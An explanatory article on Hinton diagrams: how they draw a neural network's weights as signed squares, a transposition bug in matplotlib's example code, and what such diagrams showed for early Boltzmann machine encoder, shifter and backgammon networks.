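# Hinton diagrams and early pictures of trained neural network weights

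## What is a Hinton diagram, and how is one drawn?

A Hinton diagram is a picture of a table of signed numbers, usually the weights of an artificial neural network. Each number is drawn as a square whose area shows the number's size and whose colour, white or black, shows its sign. The diagram is named after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and an early example appears in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985). The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled perception and thought with networks of simple neuron-like elements, used these diagrams to find out what a network had learned. When the network's input was a picture, they also drew the weights on a single element's inputs as an image, with each weight at the position of its pixel.

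### Units, weights and training

Such a network is made of units, each of which takes in numbers and sends out one number, its activity. Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, describes how a unit does this in two stages. First the unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection and adds the products to get its total input. Then an input-output function turns the total input into the unit's own activity. A linear unit's output is proportional to its total input. A threshold unit switches its output between two levels when the total input passes a fixed value. A sigmoid unit's output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, typically 1/(1 + e^−x) for a total input of x, which rises from near 0 to near 1.

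A weight is a signed multiplier. Activity in the sending unit raises the receiving unit's total if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A weight close to zero has almost no effect, at least when activities stay within a modest range.

Most units also have a bias, a constant that joins the weighted sum whatever the inputs are. It does the work of a threshold with the sign reversed: a unit that should switch on when its weighted inputs exceed 2 can instead add −2 to them and switch on above zero. Ackley and his co-authors handle this with a small trick. They imagine one extra unit that is permanently on, and treat each bias as the weight on a link from that unit. For anyone drawing a network the trick is handy, because a bias then becomes one more weight and can have a square like the rest. In symbols, the total input to unit j is

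x_j = b_j + Σ_i w_ji y_i

where y_i is the activity of sending unit i, w_ji is the weight from i to j, and b_j is the bias of j.

Hinton describes the most common kind of network as having three layers. Input units hold the raw data, hidden units receive activity from the input layer and pass activity to the output layer, and output units give the answer. His example is a network for reading handwritten digits. It has 256 input units, each recording whether there is ink in one small area of the image, followed by nine hidden units and ten output units, one for each digit. The person who sets up the task decides what the input and output units stand for, but what the hidden units stand for is determined by training.

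Training usually starts from small random weights. The experimenter presents an image of a digit, compares the ten output activities with the desired ones, and computes an error from the squared differences. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error, by an amount proportional to the rate at which the error changes with that weight. The cycle repeats over many images until the network classifies them correctly. Back-propagation computes these rates efficiently, starting with the output layer and using its rates to get those for earlier layers. Hinton credits its invention to Paul Werbos, around 1974. It became popular only after *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that it could train hidden units to form useful representations of the input.

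The weights a network learns are usually stored in weight matrices, each a table of all the weights from one group of units to another. The matrices here have one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, uses the same order, so a layer with 20 inputs and 30 outputs has a matrix of 30 rows and 20 columns. Hinton's digit network needs two matrices, one with 9 rows and 256 columns and one with 10 rows and 9 columns, which together hold 2,394 weights, not counting biases.

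A printout of 2,394 numbers is very hard to interpret. Craven and Shavlik (1992), in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, attribute this to the way that what a network has learned is spread over many real-valued parameters, none of which is by itself a rule or concept that a person could read off. Each weight is only one term in a sum, so its size matters relative to the others; 1.5 is large in a row of weights near 0.2 and negligible in a row of weights near 30. In print, −0.4 and −3.0 take up the same space, and only a minus sign distinguishes a weight that pushes a unit down from one that pushes it up. Readers have to work number by number to find patterns such as a run of neighbouring weights with the same sign or two rows that are mirror images of each other. Craven and Shavlik's solution is to view the parameters as pictures.

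### The drawing rule

Drawing the diagram takes four steps.

1. Paint a grey rectangle and divide it into cells, one for each weight, with sides of length 1.
2. Choose a maximum, w_max. A weight of this size will fill its cell completely.
3. For each weight w, draw a square in the middle of its cell with side √(|w| / w_max), where |w| is the weight without its sign.
4. Colour the square white if w is positive and black if w is negative.

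A weight of zero leaves the grey background bare. The background is grey so that the white squares for positive weights and the black squares for negative weights show up equally well.

The third step takes a square root because viewers see the area of each square, but the program has to specify its side. A side of √(|w| / w_max) gives an area of |w| / w_max, so doubling the weight doubles the area. Without the root, the area would grow with the square of the weight. A weight twice as large would get four times the area, and a weight one tenth the size of its neighbour would get one hundredth of the area, too small to see on most screens.

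Programs set w_max differently. In Netlab, a set of neural network routines for MATLAB, Ian Nabney's *hintmat.m* uses the largest weight in the matrix, then multiplies every side by 0.9 so that even the largest square keeps a thin grey margin. Some programs also let the user change the root. In MathWorks' *plotwb*, the current MATLAB function, the default root of 2 makes each square's area proportional to the size of its weight, and a higher root enlarges the small squares relative to the big ones.

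### A worked example

Take three sending units, inputs 1 to 3, and two receiving units, A and B. The weight matrix has a row for A and a row for B:

```
A:    3.0   -1.5    0.2
B:   -0.4    2.0   -3.0
```

Let w_max be 4. The weight from input 1 to A is 3.0, so its square should cover 3.0/4 = 0.75 of the cell, and its side is √0.75, or about 0.87, of the cell's width. The same arithmetic gives the sizes of the other five squares.

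| Connection | Weight | Share of the cell covered | Side of the square | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.87 | white |
| Input 2 to A | −1.5 | 0.375 | 0.61 | black |
| Input 3 to A | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | white |
| Input 1 to B | −0.4 | 0.10 | 0.32 | black |
| Input 2 to B | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | white |
| Input 3 to B | −3.0 | 0.75 | 0.87 | black |

The finished picture is two cells high and three wide. The top row has a large white square, a medium black one and a tiny white one, so input 1 excites unit A strongly, input 2 inhibits it half as strongly, and input 3 has almost no effect. The bottom row has a small black square, a fairly large white one and a large black one, so input 1 inhibits unit B slightly, input 2 excites it, and input 3 inhibits it even more strongly than input 2 excites it. Each column has one white square and one black, which means that every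 input pushes A and B in opposite directions.

Calculating the weighted sums confirms this. With no biases, and with input 1 at activity 1 and the others at 0, A has a total input of 3.0 and B has −0.4. If both are sigmoid units, their activities are about 0.95 and 0.40. With only input 2 on, the totals are −1.5 and 2.0, and the activities are about 0.18 and 0.88. But with inputs 1 and 2 both on, the totals are almost equal, at 1.5 for A and 1.6 for B. Few people would predict this from the squares, because they would have to subtract a black area from a white area by eye in both the top and bottom rows. The drawing shows which single inputs matter to a unit much better than it shows the combined effect of several inputs.

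A bias can be drawn in an extra column. If A had a bias of −2.0, its row would end with a black square of side 0.71. A's total would then be 1.0 with input 1 alone and −0.5 with inputs 1 and 2 together.

### One grid for a matrix, or one box for each unit

The example uses a single grid for the whole matrix, as does most software. SNNS, a simulator from the University of Stuttgart, numbers the sending units along the top of the grid and the receiving units down both sides. On black-and-white screens, SNNS's *Weight Display* uses filled squares for positive weights and empty frames for negative ones. The older MATLAB function in *Hinton graph of weight matrix* draws the same grid with green for positive and red for negative. A reader therefore has to check the key instead of assuming that the diagram uses white and black.

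A whole-matrix grid works best when the matrix is small. RDocumentation's *gghinton*, the page for an R package that dates from April 2026, recommends a heat map (a grid of equal cells in which colour shows each value) for matrices larger than about 50 rows by 50 columns, because each square in a Hinton diagram would have only a few pixels at usual plotting sizes. The first matrix of Hinton's digit network has 256 columns, well over that limit. Whole-matrix grids would also split each hidden unit's weights between two pictures, with its incoming weights in a row of the 9-by-256 matrix and its outgoing weights in a column of the 10-by-9 matrix.

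The 1985 display by Ackley and colleagues instead has one shaded box for each unit. The network has ten units in rows of four, two and four, and the boxes are arranged in the same way. Each box is also a small map of the entire network. The weight between two units appears in the first unit's box, at the position the second unit occupies in the network. No unit connects to itself, so a unit's own position in its box is used for its bias. Each connection appears twice, once in the box of each unit it joins. In the printed diagram, a weight of −30 between the first and last units of the top row appears as a black square in the top right corner of the first unit's box and the top left corner of the last unit's box.

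Drawn this way, the small example above would need five boxes. A and B would each have a box of three squares, and each of the three inputs would have a box of two. Each weight appears twice, so the six weights take twelve squares, but all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are in one place. This suits hidden units well, and Hinton's 1992 article still uses the arrangement for the digit network. It has nine panels, one for each hidden unit, and each panel shows that unit's 256 incoming weights and ten outgoing weights. Red marks excitatory weights, which push the receiving unit up, and yellow marks inhibitory weights, which push it down.

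The boxes don't draw the connections between units. WPI's *Preliminary Research*, a review of visualization software from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, reproduces diagrams from Craven and Shavlik's survey for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each box has the weights from the inputs at the bottom, those to or from hidden units in the middle and those to the output at the top. The review finds it easy to work out the purpose of a single unit from its box, but hard to understand how the units act together. Wejchert and Tesauro made the same complaint in *Neural Network Visualization* and drew the network itself instead. In their "bond diagram", each unit is a circle, and triangles extend from it towards the units it feeds, with longer triangles for larger weights. This works well for the nine-unit network they show. The digit network would need 2,304 triangles between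 its first two layers, and these would cross and be hard to read, while squares in a grid don't cross.

### The code that most people run

Anyone who draws a Hinton diagram today is likely to start from a short Python function. Warde-Farley (2010) presented it in *A function for drawing Hinton diagrams with matplotlib* and modelled it on MATLAB code that Hinton had supplied. The SciPy Cookbook, a collection of recipes for scientific programming, includes nearly the same code. The official examples for matplotlib, the standard plotting library for Python, include a rewritten version that draws a different picture from the Cookbook's.

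The Cookbook function, on the page by Spacek (2009), *Hinton diagrams with matplotlib*, follows the four steps closely. It reads the height and width of the matrix and paints a grey rectangle of that size. If the user has not given a maximum, it takes the largest weight, ignoring signs, and rounds it up to a power of two. In the worked example the largest weight is 3.0, so the function would set w_max to 4, the value used there. Because of this rounding, the largest square always covers more than half of its cell. If the largest weight is exactly 4, its square fills the cell, but a largest weight of 4.1 raises w_max to 8 and shrinks every square to about half its former area.

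The function then looks up the weight for each cell as `W[y,x]`, using the row as the vertical position and the column as the horizontal one. It counts heights downwards so that the first row is at the top. It limits each square's area to 1, so no square extends past its cell, even if the user sets `w_max` lower than the largest weight.

Matplotlib's *Hinton diagrams* keeps the power-of-two rule and computes the side as `np.sqrt(abs(w) / max_weight)`, which is the formula given above. It drops the limit on area. With w_max set to 2, a weight of 3.0 would get a square of side 1.22 and spill over its neighbours. The more serious change is in the line that steps through the matrix:

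```
for (x, y), w in np.ndenumerate(matrix):
```

Matplotlib's official example draws the matrix transposed, so each row runs down the page as a column. The code gets each entry and its position from `ndenumerate`, a function in NumPy, Python's library for numerical arrays. This function gives the row number first, counting from zero. In NumPy's documentation, the entry 2 in the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 has the position (0, 1), which is row 0, column 1. The matplotlib code uses the row number as the horizontal coordinate, `x`, and the column number as the vertical coordinate, `y`. A later line inverts the vertical axis so that `y` increases downwards.

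In the two-by-three example, the picture is two cells wide and three high. The left column shows the weights into A as a large white square, a medium black one and a tiny white one, from top to bottom. A reader who expects one row for each receiving unit would think there were three receiving units with two inputs each, and would mistake the −0.4 weight from input 1 to B for the weight from input 2 to A.

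The exchange of rows and columns isn't noticeable in the published example, which draws a 20-by-20 matrix of random numbers. The outline is square either way, and one random pattern looks much like another. An earlier mistake was also hard to see in this example. In Matplotlib's *specialty_plots example code* for version 1.4.3, the function calculates `max_weight` but never uses it, so the side of each square is the square root of the weight's magnitude. The random numbers lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps every side below 0.71 and the squares within their cells. A weight of 3.0 would have produced a square 1.73 cells wide. The current version corrects the scale but still exchanges rows and columns.

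The effect of exchanging rows and columns depends on the matrix. When the two layers differ in size, the reader can detect the exchange from the shape of the picture. In a Boltzmann machine, the kind of network in the 1985 paper, a link has the same weight in both directions, so the table of weights between all its units is symmetric and the exchange changes nothing. The mistake is hard to notice when the matrix is square but not symmetric, such as one between two layers of 20 units each. The picture then looks normal, but every statement a reader makes from it about which unit drives which is backwards.

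One can fix this by passing the function the transposed matrix, `hinton(W.T)`, or by swapping the two names in the loop so that it begins `for (y, x), w`. The Python package latents has its own version of the function, with the names in that order.

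## Where did the display come from, and what did the first ones show?

The box display that Ackley and colleagues published in 1985 came out of research on the Boltzmann machine, a network whose hidden units develop their own code for the data. The learning rule has a mathematical justification, but the researchers could not tell from it what any particular hidden unit would come to represent, so they had to look at the weights.

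### The Boltzmann machine

Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann machine*, describes the machine as a network of neuron-like units with symmetric connections that make random decisions about whether to be on or off. An active unit has the state 1 and an inactive unit the state 0. Every pattern of states across the network has an energy. As Hinton (2024) explains in *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides of a Nobel Prize lecture, one adds up the weights between all pairs of active units to get the pattern's goodness, and the energy is the goodness with its sign reversed. With biases included, the formula is

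E = −Σ_{i<j} w_ij s_i s_j − Σ_i b_i s_i

where s_i is the state of unit i, w_ij is the weight between units i and j, and b_i is the bias of i.

Suppose units A and B are on, unit C is off, all biases are zero and the weight between A and B is 3. The energy is then −3. If C has a weight of −5 to A and 1 to B, turning it on would raise the energy by 4. C's total input is −5 + 1 = −4, the same number with its sign reversed, so C's inputs alone show that it should stay off. The total input to any unit equals the amount by which turning that unit on lowers the network's energy.

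If each unit in a network followed the sign of its total input, the network would soon reach a pattern that switching any one unit would not improve, even if a much better pattern existed. The Boltzmann machine avoids getting stuck this way by making the switching probabilistic. A unit with total input x turns on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), where T acts as a temperature. At a high temperature each unit is on about half the time, and at a low temperature it behaves almost like a threshold unit. A run starts hot and cools gradually, a procedure called simulated annealing.

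Training compares the network's behavior with and without data. With data, the experimenter clamps the visible units (those that hold the examples) to a training pattern and lets the hidden units settle in response. Without data, the whole network runs freely. The learning rule raises the weight between two units if they are on together more often with data than without, and lowers it if they are on together less often. Over many cycles, the patterns that the free-running network produces come to resemble the training patterns. Nobody supplies target states for the hidden units, so their weights become whatever helps produce this resemblance.

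### One encoder, drawn at three stages

The network in the 1985 display solves a small communication task, the 4-2-4 encoder problem. It has two visible groups of four units each, V1 and V2, with two hidden units between them. In every training pattern, one unit in V1 and its counterpart in V2 are on, and all the others are off. V1 and V2 are not directly connected, so the two hidden units have to transmit which unit is on. Two on-off units have four joint states, one for each pattern. Because all the weights start at zero, training also has to establish a shared code for V1 and V2 that determines which hidden state stands for which unit.

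The display has 66 squares. Each unit's box is a map of the whole network, so each of the 28 links appears twice, once in the box of each unit it connects, and each of the ten biases appears once. Empty positions show which units are not linked. The bottom row of a V1 unit's box is empty because V1 has no links to V2, and a hidden unit's box is empty at the other hidden unit's position. The two squares in the middle row of a visible unit's box show the code for that unit. A white square means that the hidden unit at that position tends to be on when the visible unit is on, and a black square means that it tends to be off.

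Ackley and colleagues drew the same network after 4, 60 and 120 learning cycles. Every weight moved up or down by 2 in each cycle, so after four cycles no weight could be larger than 8 in either direction. Most weights are negative at this stage, and the first cycle explains why. The experimenters added noise to the training patterns, turning each active unit off with probability 0.15 and each inactive unit on with probability 0.05. Two units in the same visible group are therefore on together in about 2% of the clamped patterns. In the free network, where all weights are still zero, each unit is on half the time, independently of the others, so any two are on together 25% of the time. The learning rule lowers the weight between the two visible units because they are on together less often with data than without. A hidden unit and a visible unit are on together 12.5% of the time with data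 and 25% without, so their weight falls too.

The black squares that appear early show negative weights, which make the units of each visible group suppress one another until only one stays on. This cuts the 256 possible patterns over the eight visible units to 16 likely ones. Four of these are correct, and the other 12 pair a unit of V1 with the wrong unit of V2. The network can rule those 12 out only by using its hidden units.

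By 60 cycles each hidden unit has sizeable weights to all eight visible units. Its weight to each V1 unit has the same sign and roughly the same size as its weight to the matching V2 unit, so the boxes for V1 and V2 now look alike and the two groups share a code. The picture also shows a mistake in the code. The first and fourth units of each group both have a black square followed by a white one, so both are represented by the left hidden unit being off and the right one being on. That hidden state therefore doesn't determine which of the two V2 units should be on, and at least one other hidden state is unused.

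The learning rule fixes this without any special mechanism. When the network runs freely, the shared hidden state excites both units, so they often turn on together, which they almost never do in the training data. The rule therefore keeps lowering the weight between them, and as they inhibit each other more strongly, their codes diverge. After 120 cycles, all four codes are in use.

The effect of the conflict is still visible in the finished network, where the weight between the first and fourth units of V1 is −30. Ackley and colleagues explain that visible units with similar codes inhibit each other most. At a step of 2 per cycle, a weight needs at least 15 more downward steps than upward ones to reach −30. A weight of this size has a large effect at a temperature of 10, where the experiments ended each run. When the first unit is on, it divides the odds of the fourth unit being on by e³,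 or about 20.

The second unit in each group has a positive bias because its code is the one with both hidden units off. A unit that is off contributes nothing to another unit's total input. The second unit's neighbours inhibit it, and so does either hidden unit when it is on, so only the bias can turn it on. Many later programs leave out the bias squares by default, and someone reading the diagram without them would conclude that the unit could never be active.

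One set of pictures follows a single network, whose success was typical. Ackley and colleagues ran 250 tests, and the network found four different codes every time, after a median of 110 cycles and a maximum of 1,810. They also drew an encoder with three hidden units, one more than it needs. It quickly found four different codes, then rearranged them until every two codes differed in at least two hidden units. In the boxes, any two visible units of a group therefore have opposite colours in at least two of the three middle squares.

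The display was impractical for larger networks. An encoder with two groups of 40 visible units and ten hidden units would have needed 90 boxes and 4,810 squares. Ackley and colleagues checked this network's codes numerically instead. They treated each visible unit's code, its ten weights to the hidden units, as a vector and computed the cosine of the angle between every pair of vectors, which is 1 for identical codes. No pair scored above 0.73, but many pairs reached 0.8 or more after the researchers shuffled the same weights at random. This comparison was stronger evidence that the network had spread its codes out than looking at the squares could have been.

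### Other displays from the same researchers

The display may be older than the 1985 article. In 1984 Hinton, Sejnowski and Ackley issued a technical report at Carnegie Mellon University, *Boltzmann Machines: Constraint-Satisfaction Networks That Learn*, which already described the encoder problems. In the next report in the university's series, *Variations on the Boltzmann Machine Learning Algorithm*, Derthick (1984) refers readers to it and thanks Ackley for writing the group's Boltzmann machine simulator. Derthick prints weights as ordinary numbers, such as −18.2 and 16.7, in a table and beside a sketch of the network. This is weak evidence about when the squares came into use, because the network has only four units and seven weights, counting biases, and seven numbers are easy to read.

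*Separating Figure from Ground with a Boltzmann Machine*, a 1987 chapter by Sejnowski and Hinton, uses a different drawing. Their network marks the inside of an outlined shape. Square figure units record which small regions of the image belong to the shape, and edge units, drawn as arrowheads, record which side of each line is the inside. To show one unit's weights, the chapter places that unit in the middle of a map and draws the units linked to it around it, in white for excitatory weights and black for inhibitory ones. As in the encoder display, position on the map identifies the other unit. The caption gives the strengths as numbers, since the size of a symbol doesn't show them. The weight is 10 between neighbouring figure units, 12 from an edge unit to the figure unit it points at, −12 to the one it points away from, and −15 between the two edge units that compete for the same line.

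Two such maps are enough to describe a network of 2,000 units, because all figure units have the same pattern of links and so do all edge units, apart from their orientation. Sejnowski and Hinton designed these patterns, setting the weights by hand through trial and error with various outlines. The maps didn't need squares of different sizes because the hand-set weights had only a few round values, which fit in a caption, whereas training produces a different value for every link.

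### The shifter network

*Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton and Sejnowski, used the squares to show a network with a harder task. A row of eight input units, V1, receives a random pattern of ons and offs. A second row of eight, V2, receives the same pattern, either unchanged or shifted one place to the left or right. A value shifted off one end reappears at the other. The network has to identify the shift from the two rows, and it has three output units, one for each possibility.

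No single input indicates which way the pattern moved. A given unit of V2 is equally likely to be on whatever the shift, so a direct weight from it to an output unit doesn't help. Combinations of inputs do help. For example, a right shift is more likely if the fourth unit of V1 and the fifth unit of V2 are both on. Each connection in a Boltzmann machine relates only two units, so the network needed hidden units to represent such combinations. It had 24, each connected to all 16 inputs and all three outputs but not to the other hidden units.

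The picture has a box for each hidden unit. Two rows of eight squares show the weights to V1 and V2, three squares above them show the weights to the outputs, and one in the corner shows the threshold. Squares for corresponding positions in V1 and V2 are in the same column. Because of this alignment, a unit that detects a shift has its main weights on a diagonal, and a unit that detects no shift has them one above the other.

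The unit at the top left of the picture is the easiest to read. Its large white squares are at the fourth position in V1 and the fifth in V2, and it has a positive weight to the output for a right shift, so it pushes the network towards that answer when both inputs are on. But the fifth unit of V2 might also be on because the fifth unit of V1 was on and nothing moved, or because the sixth unit of V1 was on and the pattern moved left. The black squares around the white ones are negative weights to inputs like these, and they make the hidden unit less likely to come on when the pair it responds to has another explanation.

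Another type of unit detects the absence of a shift. It has two large black squares at the same position in V1 and V2, with smaller white squares on either side, so it responds most when the two middle inputs are off and their neighbours are on. If the middle position is the fourth, a shift to the right would copy the third unit of V1 into the fourth unit of V2, and a shift to the left would copy the fifth. Both of those V1 units are on, but the fourth unit of V2 is off, so the pattern cannot have moved in either direction. Someone who looked only at the white squares would think the unit responds just to the neighbours, and would miss its two largest weights.

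Most of the working detectors are local, with large weights at a few adjacent positions and small ones elsewhere. This locality comes from the task, because a pattern that moves by at most one place creates correlations only between positions that are the same or adjacent. It was not built into the wiring, since every hidden unit was connected to all 16 inputs and the network had no information about which inputs were adjacent. Similar detectors also appear at different positions along the rows. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weight that the data do not keep large, so readers had some reason to think the large squares showed weights that mattered for the task.

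Five of the 24 hidden units seem to do nothing useful, which would leave 19 working units. An active unit in V1 can be in any of eight positions and can move in three ways, so 24 pairs of inputs point to a particular shift. If each hidden unit handled only one pair, 19 units could not cover them all.

The network made many mistakes. Its accuracy ranged from 50% with one active unit in V1 to 89% with five. Guessing would give about 33%, so the hidden units had clearly learned something about shifts. But the network got half of the single-unit cases wrong, even though comparing the active unit's position in the two rows is enough to find the right answer. The picture shows good detectors for some pairs of inputs. It doesn't show how often the whole network chooses the right shift, and a reader impressed by the unit at the top left would probably overestimate the network's accuracy.

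### A diagram of a backgammon player

The name "Hinton diagram" appeared in print soon afterwards, in a figure caption in Tesauro and Sejnowski's *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, a paper for the 1987 NIPS conference. No earlier use has been found. The caption explains the squares but not the name, and it cites no source for the name. Sejnowski had co-written the 1985 article, and the name may already have been in everyday use among people who worked on these networks. The weight display program was new, however, and Tesauro and Sejnowski thank Subutai Ahmad for writing it.

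Their networks judge moves in backgammon, a race between two sets of pieces, or men, around a board of 24 locations. Two or more men of one colour on a location make a "point", where the opponent cannot land. A single man is a "blot", which the opponent can hit and send back to the start. A conventional program lists the legal moves for a roll of the dice, the network scores each one, and the system plays the highest-scoring move. For training, Tesauro, a strong player, assembled 3,202 positions and rated moves in each on a scale from −100 to +100. The networks learned from these ratings by back-propagation.

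The network in the diagram has 651 input units, one output unit and no hidden units, so an ordinary whole-matrix grid would show its weights as a single line of 651 squares. Tesauro and Sejnowski arranged the weights in a table instead. The lower part has 24 rows, one for each board location, and 23 columns, lettered A to W. Most columns stand for a particular number of men at the location before the move or a particular change in that number. The rows above are for inputs representing captured men, the dice and features the researchers had computed in advance, such as the number of points White holds near home.

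With the weights arranged this way, many columns have a consistent colour from top to bottom. The longer journal version, *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1989), describes the most informative of these columns. The network always plays White, and the inner board is the last quarter of a player's route.

| Column | What the inputs stand for | What the weights favour |
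|---|---|---|
| L | The move makes a point | Making points, with large white squares |
| R | The move breaks a point | Keeping points intact |
| M, N, O | The move piles more men on an existing point | Not piling men in the opponent's inner board or on advanced points in White's own |
| S, T | The move takes surplus men off a point | Taking surplus men off points in the opponent's inner board |
| W | The chance that a blot at the location will be hit | Leaving few blots exposed |

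Column L shows that making a point is good almost regardless of where it is. The network had to learn this separately for each of the 24 locations, because each has its own weights, the design doesn't tie those weights together, and the network receives no information about which inputs belong to the same kind of move. The consistency therefore comes from the training examples, but the researchers' table makes it visible. In random order, the same weights would look like noise, and only someone who already knew what each input meant could have sorted them into columns.

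Columns M to O are useful because they are less uniform. The value of piling depends on the part of the board, so the colour or size changes within each column.

Tesauro and Sejnowski chose a network without hidden units for the picture because each weight in such a network has a direct effect on the score. A white square always raises the score when its input is on, and a black square always lowers it. But the network can only add up the separate effects of its inputs. It cannot make the value of one feature depend on another, for instance by lowering the score more for an exposed blot when the opponent has a strong inner board, unless someone supplies an input for that combination. The consistent columns are evidence that a judgement holds across locations, but not that it holds in every situation, because the network could not express such exceptions.

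The best player was a different network, with 459 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 units each. It won about 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, while a network with the same inputs and no hidden units won about 50%. On 1,000 test positions, the network with hidden layers agreed with the human choice of move 54.0% of the time, and the one without them 48.5%. The diagram doesn't show what the hidden layers had learned to produce this difference. Tesauro and Sejnowski called the analysis of trained weights an exceedingly difficult problem and wrote that "much of the network's knowledge remains inaccessible."

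### An input that stood for two things

The backgammon networks also had a fault that a diagram could easily have hidden. An earlier version used 16 inputs for each location. Ten described the men there before the move, and six described the men there afterwards, but only if their number had changed. One of the six came on whenever the location ended up with two or more of White's men. (Its number is 12 in the conference paper and 13 in the journal version.)

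After training, this network tended to pile men on certain points, especially White's 5 point, which is location 20. In one position, White has rolled a 5 and a 1. Most people would move two men from location 4, one to 5 and the other to 9. The network instead moved one man from 4 to 9 and another from 19 to 20, where White already had a point. This is a bad move because it wastes a man that White needs to make further points.

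Tesauro and Sejnowski traced the mistake to the input that indicated two or more men, not to the training examples. This input came on when a move made the point at location 20, and training gave it a strong positive weight because making that point is one of the most valuable things a player can do. But it also came on when a move added a third or fourth man to a point that was already there. The bad move then got the same credit as a good one, which could outweigh the penalty for a poor distribution of men. When the researchers replaced the input with separate ones for making a point and for other changes, the network stopped piling men up and played much better overall.

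In a Hinton diagram, the faulty input would have appeared as a large white square. A reader would have labelled it "making the 5 point" and found it sensible. The weight was right for that meaning but wrong for the input's other meaning, and the square's size and colour could not show that there were two. The 651-input network in the published diagram has separate columns for making points and piling men, so each square there has a narrower meaning.

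The researchers discovered the fault by watching the network play, and they learned much more the same way. Tesauro played 20 games against a later version with 48 hidden units and lost 11 of them. The network was lucky, because it made at least one serious blunder in nine of the games and still won five of those. Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated that it would normally win 35% to 40% of its games against an expert. Its mistakes fell into recognisable groups. For example, it often failed to escape from behind a blockade, because many training positions had taught it to stay put and it had not learned the exceptions. A problem like this involves many inputs at once, so there is no obvious place to look for it in a weight diagram.

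### Regularities in the squares

The encoder, the shifter and the backgammon network perform very different tasks, but their weights share some patterns. The most common is a contrast between positive and negative weights, so readers need the black squares as well as the white ones to interpret each diagram. Opposite signs mark competing units in the encoder and rival explanations in the shifter. In the backgammon network, they separate moves that make a point from moves that break one.

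Local weights appear only in the shifter diagram. The backgammon diagram could not have shown them because a single output unit receives the weights from every location, and the encoder diagram could not have because the encoder has no spatial layout.

The two larger networks both repeat similar weights across positions, but in different forms. In the shifter, separate hidden units have similar detectors at different positions, while in the backgammon network, one output unit has similar weights for the same kind of move at different locations. Both networks had to learn these similar weights separately for each position, which takes more training examples. Tesauro and Sejnowski proposed building in the regularity by also applying a fraction of each weight change to the weights for neighbouring locations. The network would then treat nearby locations roughly alike from the start, so a reader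 could no longer assume that uniform columns in the resulting diagram were learned from the data.

Idle units are the hardest to recognise by eye. In a network like the shifter, a hidden unit is plainly idle if its weights to all the outputs are close to zero, but a unit with large weights can also be useless. Derthick found that hidden units with little influence from the data tend to develop weights that are all positive or all negative, which leaves them always on or always off. Derthick's colleagues called this "suicide". The cause is random error in the estimates of how often two units are on together. The error is largest for a unit that is on about half the time, so its weights keep moving. Once the unit is nearly always on or off, the error almost vanishes and the weights stay where they are. Derthick compares this to loose gravel on a busy road, which collects at the sides because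 cars disturb it less there.

A unit that is always on acts as a bias, and one that is always off has no effect. In a Hinton diagram, either could have a box full of large squares of one colour and look like one of the most important units in the network. One has to record the unit's activity while the network runs to find out that it never changes.

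## What did researchers learn by plotting a unit's input weights as an image?

A weight image shows each of a unit's input weights at the position of its input. Researchers in the late 1980s looked in these images for things they could recognise, such as a road or a rising tone. They usually read the image as a template, a picture of the input that excites the unit most. Simple geometry supports this reading only under certain conditions.

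### The weight image as a template

Let x be the list of input activities and w the list of a unit's weights. Leaving out the bias, the unit's total input is the weighted sum w·x. If x and w are arrows in a space with one dimension for each pixel, then

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the arrows and θ is the angle between them. The cosine never exceeds 1, so w·x never exceeds |w| |x|, a result called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Among inputs of one fixed length, the total is therefore largest when x points in the same direction as w, which makes the best input a scaled copy of the weights. A sigmoid unit's activity rises with its total input, so the same input also gives the highest activity. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, state this result for units in the first layer, the only ones that receive the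 image directly.

As an example, take a unit that detects vertical edges in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, with these weights:

```
-1   0   1
-2   0   2
-1   0   1
```

The squares of the weights add up to 12, so |w| is √12, or about 3.46. Dividing every weight by 3.46 gives the input of length 1 with the largest total, which is also 3.46. Another input of length 1 has 0.58 in each pixel of the right column and zero elsewhere. Its total is only 2.31, because the negative weights on the left are multiplied by zero.

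Real pixels cannot be negative, however. If each pixel can take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), nothing fixes the length of the input, and one can choose the best value for each pixel separately. A pixel with a positive weight adds most at 1, and a pixel with a negative weight does least harm at 0. Where the weight is zero the value makes no difference, so 0 will do. The best input is now

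```
0   0   1
0   0   1
0   0   1
```

with a total of 4. This differs from the weight image as a program would display it in shades of grey, with −2 as black, 0 as mid-grey and 2 as white. If someone fed that grey picture back into the unit, the total would be 3. The weight image shows that the middle row counts double, which the best input does not. Erhan and colleagues tried limiting pixels to the range 0 to 1 when they searched for the best inputs to higher-layer units in networks trained on digits. The results were worse, and they suggested that a picture of a filter need not be a possible input.

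A template also doesn't show how selective the unit is, because units with the same weight image can have different biases. One white pixel in the middle of the right column adds 2 to the total, and so do two white pixels in that column's corners. With a bias of −3, both inputs leave the total below zero, but with a bias of −1, the middle pixel alone is enough to raise it above zero.

For some units, the best input is even misleading about what the unit does. In *Learning Internal Representations* (1986), a chapter on back-propagation, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network to judge whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetric about its middle. In one solution, the weights into a hidden unit are roughly in the proportions −1, 2, −4, 4, −2, 1. These weights cancel exactly for every symmetric row and never for an asymmetric one, because no combination of 1, 2 and 4, added or subtracted,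 gives zero. A second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so every asymmetric row turns on one of the two. The best on-off input for the first unit turns on every second position, so a reader who saw only that input might call the unit a stripe detector. The most important inputs are the ones that leave both units off, and a template does not show them.

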